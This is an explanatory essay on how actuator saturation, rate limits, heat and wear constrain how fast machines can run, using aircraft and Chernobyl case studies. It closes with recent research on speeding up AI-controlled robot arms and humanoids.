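Once the error *x* exceeds *U*/*p*, it grows whatever the controller does, until something breaks. Doubling the actuator's strength *U* doubles the safe region, and doubling the divergence rate *p* halves it.

For example, a hand that can accelerate at 5 m/s² can catch a stick that starts at rest only if the stick is tilted by less than 27 degrees. Delay lowers this limit, because the stick keeps falling until the hand responds. With a delay of 0.3 s and the growth factors that Leong and Doyle calculated, the limit is about 11 degrees for the 1 m stick and about 4 degrees for the 0.25 m stick.

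An operator may get little warning that the boundary is near. Stein simulated an X-29 aircraft whose control surfaces could turn only at a limited speed. The aircraft responded normally to small commands, but larger ones drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than that made the aircraft diverge. Designers of such systems therefore have to limit the operator's commands and check that the worst likely gust cannot push the system out of its safe region.

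### Why large commands arrive late

A *rate limit* is a cap on how quickly an actuator's output can change. The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* notes that all physical actuators have one because their power supply or hydraulic pressure is limited. If a control surface has to swing by *A* degrees to either side at a frequency of *ω*, its speed at the midpoint is *Aω*. An actuator with a top speed of *V* can therefore follow the command only up to a frequency of *V*/*A*, so larger commands leave less bandwidth available. By Bode's integral, a controller designed for this smaller bandwidth cannot suppress disturbances as well.

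In *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, Klyde and Mitchell apply this reasoning to the first flight of the X-15, an American rocket plane, in June 1959. The plane was gliding in to land when it began to pitch violently up and down, about once every 1.9 s (3.3 rad/s). Its horizontal tail could turn at no more than 15 degrees per second. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how that limit affects swings of different sizes.

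| Swing to either side | Tail can follow up to | Extra delay at 3.3 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 5.0 rad/s | none |
| 9 degrees | 1.7 rad/s | 0.20 s |
| 15 degrees | 1.0 rad/s | 0.33 s |

The delay arises because the tail is still moving in its original direction when the command reverses, and it keeps moving that way until its position matches the commanded one. The X-15 should not oscillate according to standard tests that ignore the rate limit.

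Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation*. The aircraft responds late, the pilot corrects harder, and the larger correction makes the next response even later. Rate limits played a part in all the catastrophic cases reviewed at the AGARD workshop. But a rate limit does not always cause an oscillation, and a 1997 flight experiment helps explain why.

Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School used a jet whose computer could imitate other aircraft, and varied its elevator's rate limit from 157 down to 10 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell report that an imitated aircraft with a stable airframe never oscillated, even at the lowest limit, although it became less pleasant to fly. The students then imitated an unstable airframe with a controller that made it respond exactly like the stable one. Every reduction in its rate limit led to at least one growing oscillation. In one run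 at 20 degrees per second, the oscillation began within about four seconds, and the safety pilot had to take over after about 15.

With its rate limit at the maximum, the unstable version needed less than 20 degrees per second for over 90% of a 20-second run. Its safety depended on meeting brief peaks in demand, so an actuator's average load is a poor guide to how much reserve it needs. Testing can also miss the problem. In a later simulator study, six of the seven pilots who flew the unstable version with a limit of 20 degrees per second lost control, but the seventh, who corrected errors less aggressively, flew it twice without trouble.

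### The Gripen crashes

The Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, is unstable, though it diverges only about half as fast as the X-29. On 2 February 1989 a prototype crashed on landing, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. Stein cites media reports that no fault was found in the control hardware.

According to Saab's account in the AGARD volume, the trouble began with sideways turbulence. The controller had made the aircraft very sensitive in roll, and very small movements of its miniature control stick could command full deflection of the control surfaces. When the surfaces reached their rate limit, the aircraft began to oscillate in roll and then in pitch. Engineers had known before the flight that the design was sensitive, but they had not yet changed it.

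The Gripen uses the same surfaces to steer and to stay stable. If the pilot's commands already move the surfaces as fast as they can go, the surfaces can't also stabilise the aircraft. Saab's engineers compared this to an invisible cliff edge, because the aircraft seems fine until the pilot suddenly loses control.

Saab first made the controls less responsive, which reduced the aircraft's agility at low speed, and later restored part of that agility. Tests then showed that full stick in both roll and pitch could still send the aircraft out of control, but Saab kept flying its few test aircraft under close supervision while it prepared a fix for the production model. In August 1993, at a public display in Stockholm, a pilot levelled the wings sharply and drove the control surfaces to their limits. The delay between stick movement and the aircraft's pitch response grew from under 100 ms to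 about 800 ms. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds.

*Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45 degrees as the typical phase margin of a modern unstable fighter. The 0.33 s delay in the X-15 table amounts to a lag of 62 degrees, which would exceed that margin.

Saab's remedy was software that makes the surfaces reverse as soon as the stick does. The German aerospace research centre DLR described simulator tests of the same idea at the AGARD workshop. With ordinary software and a rate-limited actuator, the pilot could not follow a target and fell into large oscillations, but the new software let the pilot follow it much more accurately. *Phase Compensated Rate Limiters for Alleviation of Pilot-Induced Oscillations* (2005) also found that such software can recover a large part of the lost phase. Klyde and Mitchell, however,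 call it a "patch". It does not make the actuator any faster, and Saab found that the aircraft responded less to a sudden command.

### Chernobyl as a control problem

On 26 April 1986 an electrical test at the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, ended in an explosion. The reactor was a block of graphite with about 1,600 tubes running through it, in which water flowed past the uranium fuel and boiled. Graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going, while water absorbs some of them. When more of the water turned to steam, less was left to absorb neutrons, so the power rose and made still more steam. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation, but not at low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn.

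Stein estimates from the final surge that the reactor's divergence rate was between 1.5 and 2 per second, so its power doubled in less than half a second. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the official report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, states that the emergency rods took 18 s to travel their full length, mainly because the water in their narrow channels slowed them. At Stein's rate, power would double about 40 to 50 times in that time.

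Lowering the rods also made the reaction stronger at first. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, with a column of water beneath the graphite. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there grew stronger. The IAEA report includes a Soviet commission's conclusion that with only seven rods' worth of absorption left in the core, an emergency shutdown would strengthen the reaction for the first eight seconds. About eight rods' worth was left that night.

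An operator pressed the emergency button at 01:23:40. Within three seconds the power had risen from 200 MW to more than 530 MW, and calculations cited by the commission show it increasing by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. The control rods had jammed about halfway down, and nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, an alarm signalled a burst fuel tube.

These figures imply an average growth rate of about 0.7 per second over the first five seconds, so Stein's estimate can apply only to the steepest part of the surge. The conclusion doesn't depend on that estimate, because even at 0.7 per second, power would grow about 300,000-fold in 18 s.

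Stein relied on an early account of the accident, and the IAEA report contradicts much of it:

- Stein has the power surging while the automatic control rods dropped at full speed. The commission found no increase in power before the operator pressed the button, and could not establish why the operator did so.
- Stein mentions a rule against running the reactor for long below 700 MW. No such rule existed until after the accident.
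- Stein gives the required minimum as 30 rods in the core. At the time it was the equivalent of 15.
- Stein believed that the automatic shutdowns the operators had disabled would have saved the reactor. The IAEA's advisers think that one of them, triggered by the turbines, might well have destroyed it slightly sooner, since it would have dropped the same rods.

What started the surge is still uncertain. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* gives two explanations: boiling at the bottom of the core as the flow of cooling water slowed, and the insertion of the rods. The IAEA's advisers think both probably contributed and that the rods may have been decisive.

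Stein's general point still holds after these corrections, because the reactor had reached a state from which its own actuators could not bring it back. The commission thought this had probably happened by 00:30, almost an hour before the explosion, but wanted further studies to confirm it. From then on, using the emergency rods would have damaged the core. The operators could not easily have known this, because the computer that calculated how much absorption remained was about 50 m from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. A quicker decision in the last minute would not have helped, since their only emergency control was the one that set the rods moving.

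After the accident, engineers cut the rods' travel time to 12 s, but that alone would have made little difference. They also removed the water columns and gave every reactor of this type 24 more fast rods that take effect within 2.5 s. Extra fixed absorbers and more highly enriched fuel weakened the effect of steam on the reaction, which made the reactors less unstable and gave every other safety measure more time to work.

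### What better design can change

Some saturation limits are easy to raise. A lid stops a liquid from spilling, a shaped holder keeps a part from sliding, and software can remove much of the vibration, or much of the lag that a rate limit causes. An AI that was good at engineering could probably find many such improvements.

A hydraulic actuator that moves twice as fast against the same load needs twice the fluid flow and twice the power. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) notes that generously oversizing the actuators and hydraulic systems of large aircraft adds a lot of weight and cost. A lighter arm needs less force but tends to bend more. To settle twice as fast with the same weight and damping ratio, an arm must be four times as stiff.

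Adding machines usually takes less power and energy than speeding them up to get the same increase in output. Making one arm move twice as fast takes eight times the peak power and, unless the machine recovers energy when it brakes, four times the energy per move. Adding a second arm also doubles the output, but takes only twice the peak power and no extra energy per move. Saturation therefore limits how soon a single part can arrive much more than how many parts a factory can move in an hour.

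Adding more actuators helps less when a single unstable system is running away. In 1986 Soviet experts told the IAEA that Chernobyl's many control rods made up for their slow movement. More rods absorb more neutrons per second only once their absorbing sections are in the right part of the core. The commission cited the accident as proof that the experts were wrong.

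## Wear and heat: what running faster costs

Most machines can run faster than their rated speed for a while. Manufacturers set the rating so that the motors stay cool enough and the parts last long enough, and exceeding it produces more heat and wear. Heat can stop a machine within minutes, while *wear*, the gradual loss of material or strength, usually takes months or years to end a part's working life.

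### Heat in motors

An electric motor's torque (its turning force, in newton-metres or Nm) is roughly proportional to the current in its windings. The heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, so twice the torque produces four times the heat. A motor therefore has a *continuous torque*, which it can hold indefinitely, and a higher *peak torque*, which it can hold only briefly.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RAIPAL*, describe a humanoid arm whose elbow motor can hold about 56 Nm indefinitely but 180 Nm for only 26 s. At the peak, its windings give off about ten times as much heat. The temperature *θ* after *t* seconds of steady work is

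*θ* = *θ*₀ + *PR*(1 − e^(−*t*/*t*₀)),

where *θ*₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air, *P* is the heat produced in watts, and *R* is the number of degrees that each watt eventually adds. The time constant *t*₀ is about 20 minutes for the elbow. In a burst much shorter than that, little heat escapes, so the time the motor can hold a torque falls with the square of the torque. At 90 Nm, half the peak, it could last about 104 s. The arm handled a 5 kg weight for 25 minutes, while the demonstration with 20 kg lasted one minute.

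The *duty cycle* is the share of the time that a motor works. If the motor works in short bursts and rests in between, its average heat limits the torque, and a motor with duty cycle *D* can produce its continuous torque divided by √*D*. The elbow could therefore produce 112 Nm for a quarter of the time, or 180 Nm for about a tenth of it.

Heat therefore severely limits fast moves. Halving the time of a move takes four times the force, as the previous section showed. If nearly all the torque goes into acceleration, the motor produces heat 16 times as fast for half as long, or eight times as much heat per move. A motor already at its thermal limit would then complete only an eighth as many moves per hour, because it would have to rest most of the time.

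*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) warns that the peak torque manufacturers quote often holds for less than half a second. It recommends testing actuators by repeating the load pattern of the intended task until the temperature settles.

*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team had to plan its robot's races around heat. At first, the motors of the robot, a Unitree G1, overheated and shut down after about 50 m, and it fell. The team added plates to carry heat away, trained the controller to use less torque at the hips, and wrote software that slowed the robot when its motor electronics reached 120 °C. In Beijing in August 2026, it finished the 1,500 m in under eight minutes with a speed cap of 4.0 m/s, and the electronics peaked at 119 °C. For the 100 m, the team set the speed cap at 5.6 m/s and deliberately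 used up the margin below 120 °C. The robot reached that temperature after 22 s and finished in 24.3 s.

Better control can relieve much of this. According to *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), a walking robot has to stop when any one motor overheats, so spreading the effort across motors helps even if the total heat stays the same. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), a four-legged robot carrying a 3 kg load overheated one knee motor after 7 minutes. A controller trained to take motor temperature into account kept it walking for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. Liquid cooling helps more, but it adds weight, cost and power consumption. The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 used it for its leg motors.

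### Four laws of wear

Archard's law describes surfaces that slide against each other:

*V* = *KFs*/*H*.

*V* is the volume of material lost, *F* the force pressing the surfaces together, *s* the distance they slide and *H* the hardness of the softer surface. Engineers measure *K* for each pair of materials. Speed does not appear in the formula, so a sliding part that moves twice as fast wears out in half the hours but after the same number of jobs. This holds until the extra speed heats the surfaces enough to soften them or break down the lubricant, or until it presses them together harder.

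Cutting tools are far more sensitive, because a faster cut makes the edge hotter. In 1907 the American engineer Frederick Taylor published the equation

*vTⁿ* = *C*,

where *v* is the cutting speed, *T* is the tool's life in minutes of cutting, and *n* and *C* are constants for a given tool and material. With *n* = 0.25, a typical value for carbide tools, *T* is proportional to 1/*v*⁴. Doubling the speed cuts the tool's life sixteenfold. The tool makes parts twice as fast during that shorter life, so the number of parts per tool falls eightfold.

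For ball bearings, the standard formula gives the life that 90% of a batch will reach, in millions of revolutions:

*L* = (*F*₀/*F*)³.

Here *F* is the load and *F*₀ is the bearing's load rating, the load at which *L* is one million revolutions. (Roller bearings have an exponent of 10/3.) Suppose a robot makes each move in half the time and acceleration forces dominate the load. The load is then four times as high, and the bearing's life in revolutions falls by a factor of 4³ = 64. Each move still takes the same number of revolutions, so the bearing lasts for a 64th as many moves. Each move also takes half as long, so the bearing's life in hours falls by a factor of 128.

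Repeated loads also crack metal, even when each load is far too small to break it. Basquin's law of fatigue gives the number of load cycles to failure as

*N* = *A*/*S*ᵐ,

where *S* is the size of the stress in each cycle and *A* and *m* are constants for the material and the shape of the part. The exponent *m* is about 3 for welded steel joints and often much higher for smooth parts. Many steels also have a fatigue limit, a stress below which they can last almost indefinitely. Running a machine faster can push a part over that limit and give it a finite life for the first time.

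The table shows what happens to each kind of part when a machine does every job in half the time. The last three rows assume that acceleration forces dominate.

| Part | Change in load or speed | Jobs before the part fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding surface | Twice the speed, same load | About the same |
| Cutting tool, *n* = 0.25 | Twice the speed | One eighth |
| Ball bearing | Four times the load | 1/64 |
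| Roller bearing | Four times the load | About 1/100 |
| Metal part, *m* = 5 | Four times the stress | About 1/1,000 |

Wear therefore limits speed severely in some processes and only mildly in others, even for the same part. If acceleration contributes only a tenth of a ball bearing's load, moving twice as fast raises the load by 30% and shortens the bearing's life in revolutions by a little more than half.

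### How long robots last

Industrial robots are durable. Based on interviews, *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) reports that the minimum target for operating life is typically about 16,000 hours, or nearly two years of continuous use, and that some products last as long as 80,000 hours.

The gears in their joints have similar rated lives. Harmonic Drive (2014), which makes compact gears for robots, lists a mean life of 35,000 or 50,000 hours for most of its series at the rated torque and speed. This figure is the life of a bearing inside the gear, because the company designs the flexing steel part for unlimited fatigue life. A tenth of the gears fail within about a fifth of the mean life, or 7,000 hours for the shorter-lived series.

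Nabtesco, another gear maker, starts from a rated life of only 6,000 hours, but in its worked example the average torque is a third below the rating and the speed a fifth below, and expected life rises to 29,981 hours. Nabtesco's formula uses the roller-bearing exponent of 10/3, while Harmonic Drive and Oriental Motor's *Service Life* use the cube. In all three, life in hours is also inversely proportional to speed.

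Newer and lighter machines have much less reserve. *BiPathCPG* (2026) tested a compact gearbox by swinging a 1 kg weight back and forth. The gearbox ran for 12 hours with negligible wear when torque peaked at about 8 Nm. With a longer arm, torque peaked at about 28 Nm, and a gear lost its teeth after 45 minutes. Gravity accounted for only about 11 Nm of that load, and the rest came from reversing the arm's motion. *MOBIUS* (2025) estimates that the gears in a small walking and climbing robot would last about 280,000 load cycles at the peak torque of walking. At one cycle per second, that is about 78 hours.

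Hands are the weakest part of today's humanoids. In *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), an article on the short working lives of humanoid robots, an engineer at the warehouse-robot company Geek+ says that leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, so it would wear out a hand in one to two months. One robot company complained that its robots' hands broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and said that its own tests under load reach up to a million cycles.

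Extra joints make the problem worse. In *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？* (杨, 2026), the chairman of a Chinese maker of robotic hands says that hands with many joints and a sense of touch last from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous industrial work. They cost from somewhat over 100,000 yuan (roughly $15,000) to several hundred thousand. A 150,000-yuan hand that lasts two months costs 2,500 yuan a day, far more than a Chinese factory worker earns. The chairman was promoting a rival product, but the estimate is close to Geek+'s.

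Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is lowering the price of robot hands, but makers have yet to show that multi-fingered hands can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost. The Geek+ engineer says that two-finger grippers have no real problem with lifespan but cannot handle everything in a large warehouse. Geek+ chose three fingers as a compromise, partly because that left room for sturdier motors and cables.

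### The most profitable speed

A faster machine makes more parts per hour until the stops for replacement cancel the gain. For a cutting tool, Taylor's equation shows where this happens. Let *t*c be the time it takes to change the tool, *c*t the cost of a new cutting edge, and *c*m the cost of a minute of machine time. The cost of a given length of cut is proportional to

(1/*v*) × [*c*m(1 + *t*c/*T*) + *c*t/*T*].

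It is lowest when the operator picks a speed that gives a tool life of

*T* = (1/*n* − 1)(*t*c + *c*t/*c*m).

An operator who cares only about output can ignore the price of tools, and the best tool life is then (1/*n* − 1)*t*c.

Suppose that *n* is 0.25, changing a cutting edge takes 2 minutes, a new edge costs $6 and machine time costs $1 a minute. The cost per part is lowest at the speed where an edge lasts 24 minutes, and output is highest where it lasts 6 minutes. Going from the cheapest speed to the most productive one means cutting 41% faster, but output rises by only 15% because the machine stops more often for edge changes. Each part also uses 2.8 times as many edges and costs 24% more. At twice the cheapest speed, an edge lasts only 1.5 minutes, so the machine is stopped for edge changes more than half the time and produces 7% less than at the cheapest speed.

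If an automatic changer swaps the tool in 6 seconds, the most productive tool life drops to 18 seconds. Output would be 2.4 times what it was at the original cheapest speed, but each part would use 27 times as many tools. In practice, the machine's power or vibration would probably keep the speed below this. Still, an operator with plenty of spare parts and a fast way to fit them can run a machine much harder than one who has to stop for repairs.

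### What an AI could improve

Makers of robot hands are already working on making parts faster to replace. The company in 杨's article plans a hand whose tendons, the cords that pull the fingers, take three minutes and almost no money to replace. If the hand's life is short because its tendons fail, keeping it working would then take only minor maintenance.

Better materials would make parts last much longer because wear rises steeply with load. A ball bearing with a load rating 26% higher lasts twice as long. Slowing down slightly has a similar effect. If acceleration accounts for most of the load, taking 11% longer over each move nearly doubles the number of moves a bearing can make.

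How a motor applies force during a move also affects how much it heats up. For a given maximum force, the fastest way to make the move is to accelerate fully and then brake fully. A motor that starts hard, eases off smoothly towards the middle and then brakes with gradually rising force can cover the same distance in the same time with 25% less heat. This requires a peak force 50% higher, so it suits a motor limited by cooling rather than strength.

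Lubrication depends on temperature, which most industrial robots don't measure. In *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026) propose estimating the grease's temperature with a model of how heat flows through the gearbox. They want to use the estimate to correct positioning errors, but it could also help a maintenance system slow a robot down before its grease gets too hot.

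Predicting failures is harder, mainly for lack of data. *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* (Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud, 2026) covers 21 robots from a car maker's fleet of about 5,000, with up to three years of records. Its method records the patterns of motor torque that a healthy joint produces, then counts how often the joint departs from them. The count tended to rise before a breakdown, and on the paper's overall score the method beat several neural networks, including much larger ones. But the test covered only five breakdowns, and reprogramming a robot for a new task makes the record of its healthy patterns useless.

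More computing power cannot provide data on breakdowns that have not happened yet. Engineers can make test machines break down sooner by overloading them, but they then have to use laws like Basquin's to estimate how long a normally loaded machine would last. An AI with access to a large fleet of machines would learn faster than any single factory, but a slow fault in a part designed to last for years could still take years to appear.

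### Accepting the wear

An actor in a hurry may not need its machines to last. A Harmonic Drive gear can have a mean life of 35,000 hours, or four years of nonstop work. For one common size, the catalogue allows an average torque about 1.5 times the rated torque. Running at that higher torque makes each move 22% faster if the load is mostly acceleration, but it cuts the gear's mean life to about 8,500 hours, just under a year, and a tenth of such gears fail within about 70 days. Someone who expects to replace the robot with a better model in a year might accept the shorter life.

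Heat is harder to accept than wear because it can't be left for a later repair. The same 22% gain more than doubles the heat in the motors, so motors already near their thermal limit would need better cooling before they could use it. Replacing worn gears also requires a supply of new ones and robots or people to fit them, which leaves less capacity for making new machines.

Short overloads cause very little gear wear. Harmonic Drive lets its gears exceed their normal limits a set number of times, 1,190 in its worked example, and some can take about four times the rated torque. An AI that needed one fast burst from a robot could therefore ignore gear wear and consider only heat and the strength of the parts. The same reserve helps people who need to stop a robot abruptly. Nabtesco's example allows 8,497 emergency stops at about three times the rated torque, while its hypothetical factory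 expects only 60 in five years.

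## How fast AI-controlled robots move today

Robots under AI control usually run far below their physical limits, so heat and wear matter less to them than to machines that run near those limits. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) put a simulated Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm, through 120 tasks such as stacking objects and using tools. At the controller's normal pace, the arm's hand peaked at about 0.30 m/s. Turning just one of the real arm's larger joints at its maximum of 2.62 rad/s would move a hand 0.5 m from the joint at 1.3 m/s, more than four times as fast.

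### From camera image to motor

A robot's *policy* is the program that chooses its actions from its sensor readings. Engineers now often train policies by *imitation learning*, in which people steer the robot through a task dozens or hundreds of times and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar camera images.

*VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, also on a Franka arm. The network receives the joint positions and pictures from three cameras, one on the arm's wrist. It returns a batch of 32 future positions for the arm and gripper. The arm works through these at 20 per second, so one batch covers 1.6 s of movement. A simple low-level controller runs 1,000 times a second and drives the motors towards the current target.

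The network takes about 0.1 s to compute a batch. If the arm waited for each batch, it would stand still for about 6% of the time. The robot avoids this delay by computing the next batch while the arm carries out the current one.

Many humanoid robots have another layer on top. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a reasoning model that plans the task and passes the plan to a vision-language-action model. The top layer can be slow and imprecise about time. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that a reasoning model's estimates of key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup, were off by 0.96 s on average. That is accurate enough to decide when to start the next step, but a robot needs its faster layers to catch a slipping cup.

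### Slow teachers

A policy that imitates people also copies their pace, and people are slow when they steer a robot remotely. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *DemoSpeedup* that even operators with more than 100 hours of practice struggled to move robot arms as fluently as their own hands. They cannot see the scene from every side or feel what the robot touches, the robot's joints differ from theirs, and the equipment adds a delay.

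Moon and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two large collections of demonstrations, one in which people steered a robot arm remotely and one in which they did the task directly with a handheld gripper. Far from any grasp or release, typical speeds were similar, at 228 mm/s for the robot and 274 mm/s for the handheld gripper (the measure counts rotation as well as distance). Within 2 to 4 cm of a grasp or release, the robot slowed to 45% of its usual speed and the handheld gripper to 67%, so the handheld gripper moved about 1.8 times as fast as the robot. Much of the robot's slowness therefore came from its operators' hesitation.

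Training only on the fastest demonstrations has made robots slightly faster but much less reliable. Moon and colleagues trained a policy on the fastest 16,609 of 74,546 remote-control recordings. These recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the average, but the policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all 74,546. On a real arm, a policy trained only on the fastest quarter of the demonstrations stacked cups in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for a policy trained on the full set.

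### Speeding up the demonstrations

Another approach keeps all the demonstrations but changes their timing. An engineer can thin each recording, for example by keeping every second position, and play the result at the original rate. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues found that this worked better than thinning the output of a policy that had already learned the slow pace. Thinning the output made the robot move faster than it had in training, so the images it received changed more from one to the next. Thinning the training data avoids that mismatch, but a uniform fourfold speed-up still made the robot miss cups it should have grasped and knock over cups it should have pushed.

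Researchers have therefore tried to identify the parts of a task that robots can safely do faster. Guo and colleagues first train an ordinary policy and have it propose many possible actions for each moment. If the proposals differ widely, the exact movement probably matters little, so the method speeds up that part. The robots finished tasks up to three times as fast.

*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the robot's speed as it works, slowing down when the path looks complicated or the gripper is about to open or close. It reached up to 4 times the speed of the demonstrations in simulation and 3.2 times on real robots, but its reliability was uneven. When stacking cups, the robot succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, compared with 1 of 10 for an ordinary policy that was simply sped up.

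The shape of a path can be a poor guide to how delicate a movement is. A robot arm carrying a tower of loose blocks in a straight line will topple it by accelerating too hard. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues used a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to identify the parts of each demonstration that needed care from the whole video. The model correctly identified carrying the tower as a step to do slowly. Across five tasks, their policies were on average about 2.13 times as fast as policies trained on the raw demonstrations, and 2.57 times as fast in the best case, with similar success rates.

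In *AutoSpeed* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the policy learns how fast to move. During training, it compares versions of each movement at different speeds, for example from 0.8 to 2.2 times the original, and favours the fastest one it can still predict well. This made a real two-armed robot about 1.78 times as fast on average.

Moon and colleagues trained a separate model to predict how fast a skilled person would move along a given path. They used it to retime every demonstration, including those from slower people, and then trained the policy on the retimed demonstrations. With this method a real arm stacked three cups in 3.50 s, down from 6.02 s, and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials at both speeds. A faster setting took 3.25 s and succeeded in 28.

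| Experiment | Task | Time before and after | Success before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Sorting yoghurt bottles | 56.8 s → 20.4 s | 29 of 40 → 31 of 40 |
| Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues | Inserting a plug | 46.1 s → 19.3 s | 53% → 63% |
| Hu and colleagues | Transferring a banana | 20.8 s → 11.2 s | 77% → 83% |
| Moon and colleagues | Stacking cups | 6.0 s → 3.5 s | 29 of 30 → 29 of 30 |

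The motors and the arm stayed the same in each row, so the gain came from software. The success rates show that a robot can move faster without failing more often. A shorter demonstration contains fewer decisions, and Guo and colleagues think this leaves fewer chances for small errors to accumulate. However, the samples are small, so differences of a few trials could be due to chance.

Progress across the field has been quick too. In 2025, Arachchige and colleagues' robot took 14.71 s to build a three-cup pyramid. In October 2026, Moon and colleagues' robot built the same pyramid in 3.50 s. Better algorithms explain only part of the speedup, because the two teams used different robots and Moon and colleagues' robot learned from people who held the gripper in their hands.

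Slow policies can also fail at tasks whose pace the robot doesn't control. Guo and colleagues had a two-armed robot pick bags off a conveyor belt and scan them, then doubled the belt's speed. On the faster belt, one ordinary policy succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, while the version trained on sped-up demonstrations succeeded in 27.

### The controller underneath

A fast policy also needs a low-level controller that can follow it. A common type, the proportional-derivative (PD) controller, pulls each joint towards its target like a damped spring. Moon and colleagues used one that held each target for a fifteenth of a second, then jumped to the next. It did not account for the arm's limits, so the arm fell behind when the targets moved too fast.

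Their replacement treats the policy's pace as a maximum. It calculates a smooth movement that stays within the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and torque, and slows down only where a limit requires it. When a new batch of positions arrives, the replacement joins the new path to the current motion without a jump in speed or acceleration. The calculation typically takes 28 ms, about as long as the policy's own calculation.

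This controller raised the success rate for folding a towel from 13% to 97% (from 4 to 29 of 30 trials) with the same policy, trained on the original timing. In a test of clearing rubbish into a bin, the arm placed nothing with the PD controller and 444 items an hour with the new controller. With the retimed policy as well, it placed as many as 809 an hour.

The comparison probably overstates the new controller's advantage somewhat, because the researchers restricted the PD controller for safety. They gave it softer settings and capped how far each target could be from the arm's current position. Without the cap, the arm's automatic safety stop interrupted four of five rubbish-clearing trials. An arm that is strong enough for a movement can evidently still fail at it if its software controls the movement poorly.

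### Why faster robots make mistakes

Robots fail at higher speeds partly because of *tracking error*, the distance between the position the policy commands and the arm's real position. The arm may collide with a cup it was supposed to move past, and the next camera image then shows a situation that never occurred in the demonstrations. Arachchige and colleagues found that the policy may respond with a plan that conflicts with the previous one, which makes the arm jerk and increases the error further. They reduced the problem by training the policy on the positions the robot had reached rather than the positions the operator had commanded.

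Old information causes larger errors as the arm speeds up. If a picture is 50 ms old and the network takes another 100 ms to process it, the hand moves 45 mm in that time at 0.3 m/s and 195 mm at 1.3 m/s. The robot can calculate its own movement over the delay, but the old picture cannot show that a person has since bumped the table.

Faster computing helps mainly by letting a robot check its surroundings more often at the same speed, rather than by producing commands sooner. Arachchige and colleagues show that a robot runs out of commands unless the time between them is longer than the computing delay divided by the number of new commands in each batch. For Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues' robot, with 32 commands per batch and a delay of 0.1 s, that minimum is about 3 ms. The robot used 50 ms, so it could have moved 16 times as fast before running out. But it would then have carried out each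 batch almost entirely without checking its surroundings. If it used only the first eight commands of each batch before switching to fresher ones, the minimum would be 12.5 ms, allowing four times the original pace.

Grasping and inserting leave little room for error, so a robot that rushes them often has to start again. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues raised the speed of the supposedly easy parts until the low-level controller could no longer keep up. The success rate fell by 29.7% in one task and 29.2% in another, and the completion time hardly improved because the robot used the time it saved to correct its mistakes.

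Objects also behave differently when moved quickly. In one of Arachchige and colleagues' simulations, the arm accidentally threw a can out of its workspace. On a real robot, their method wiped a board successfully in 7 of 10 trials, while the ordinary policy played faster succeeded in 9 of 10. They suspect that their method's stiff controller handled the sustained contact badly. Better training could teach a robot to expect such effects, but friction and momentum would still limit how fast it can move a loose object.

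### Humanoids and factories

Commercial systems have improved more in capability than in speed. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The model worked 20% to 30% faster than the earlier baseline, and its success rate rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task.

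In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) notes that the company did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, so the trial does not show whether the robot can keep up with a human worker.

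At this stage, reliability can affect output as much as speed does. Suppose a robot takes 10 s per part and fails on 4% of parts, and a person needs a minute to fix each failure. The failures add an average of 2.4 s per part, slightly more than a 30% increase in the robot's speed would save.

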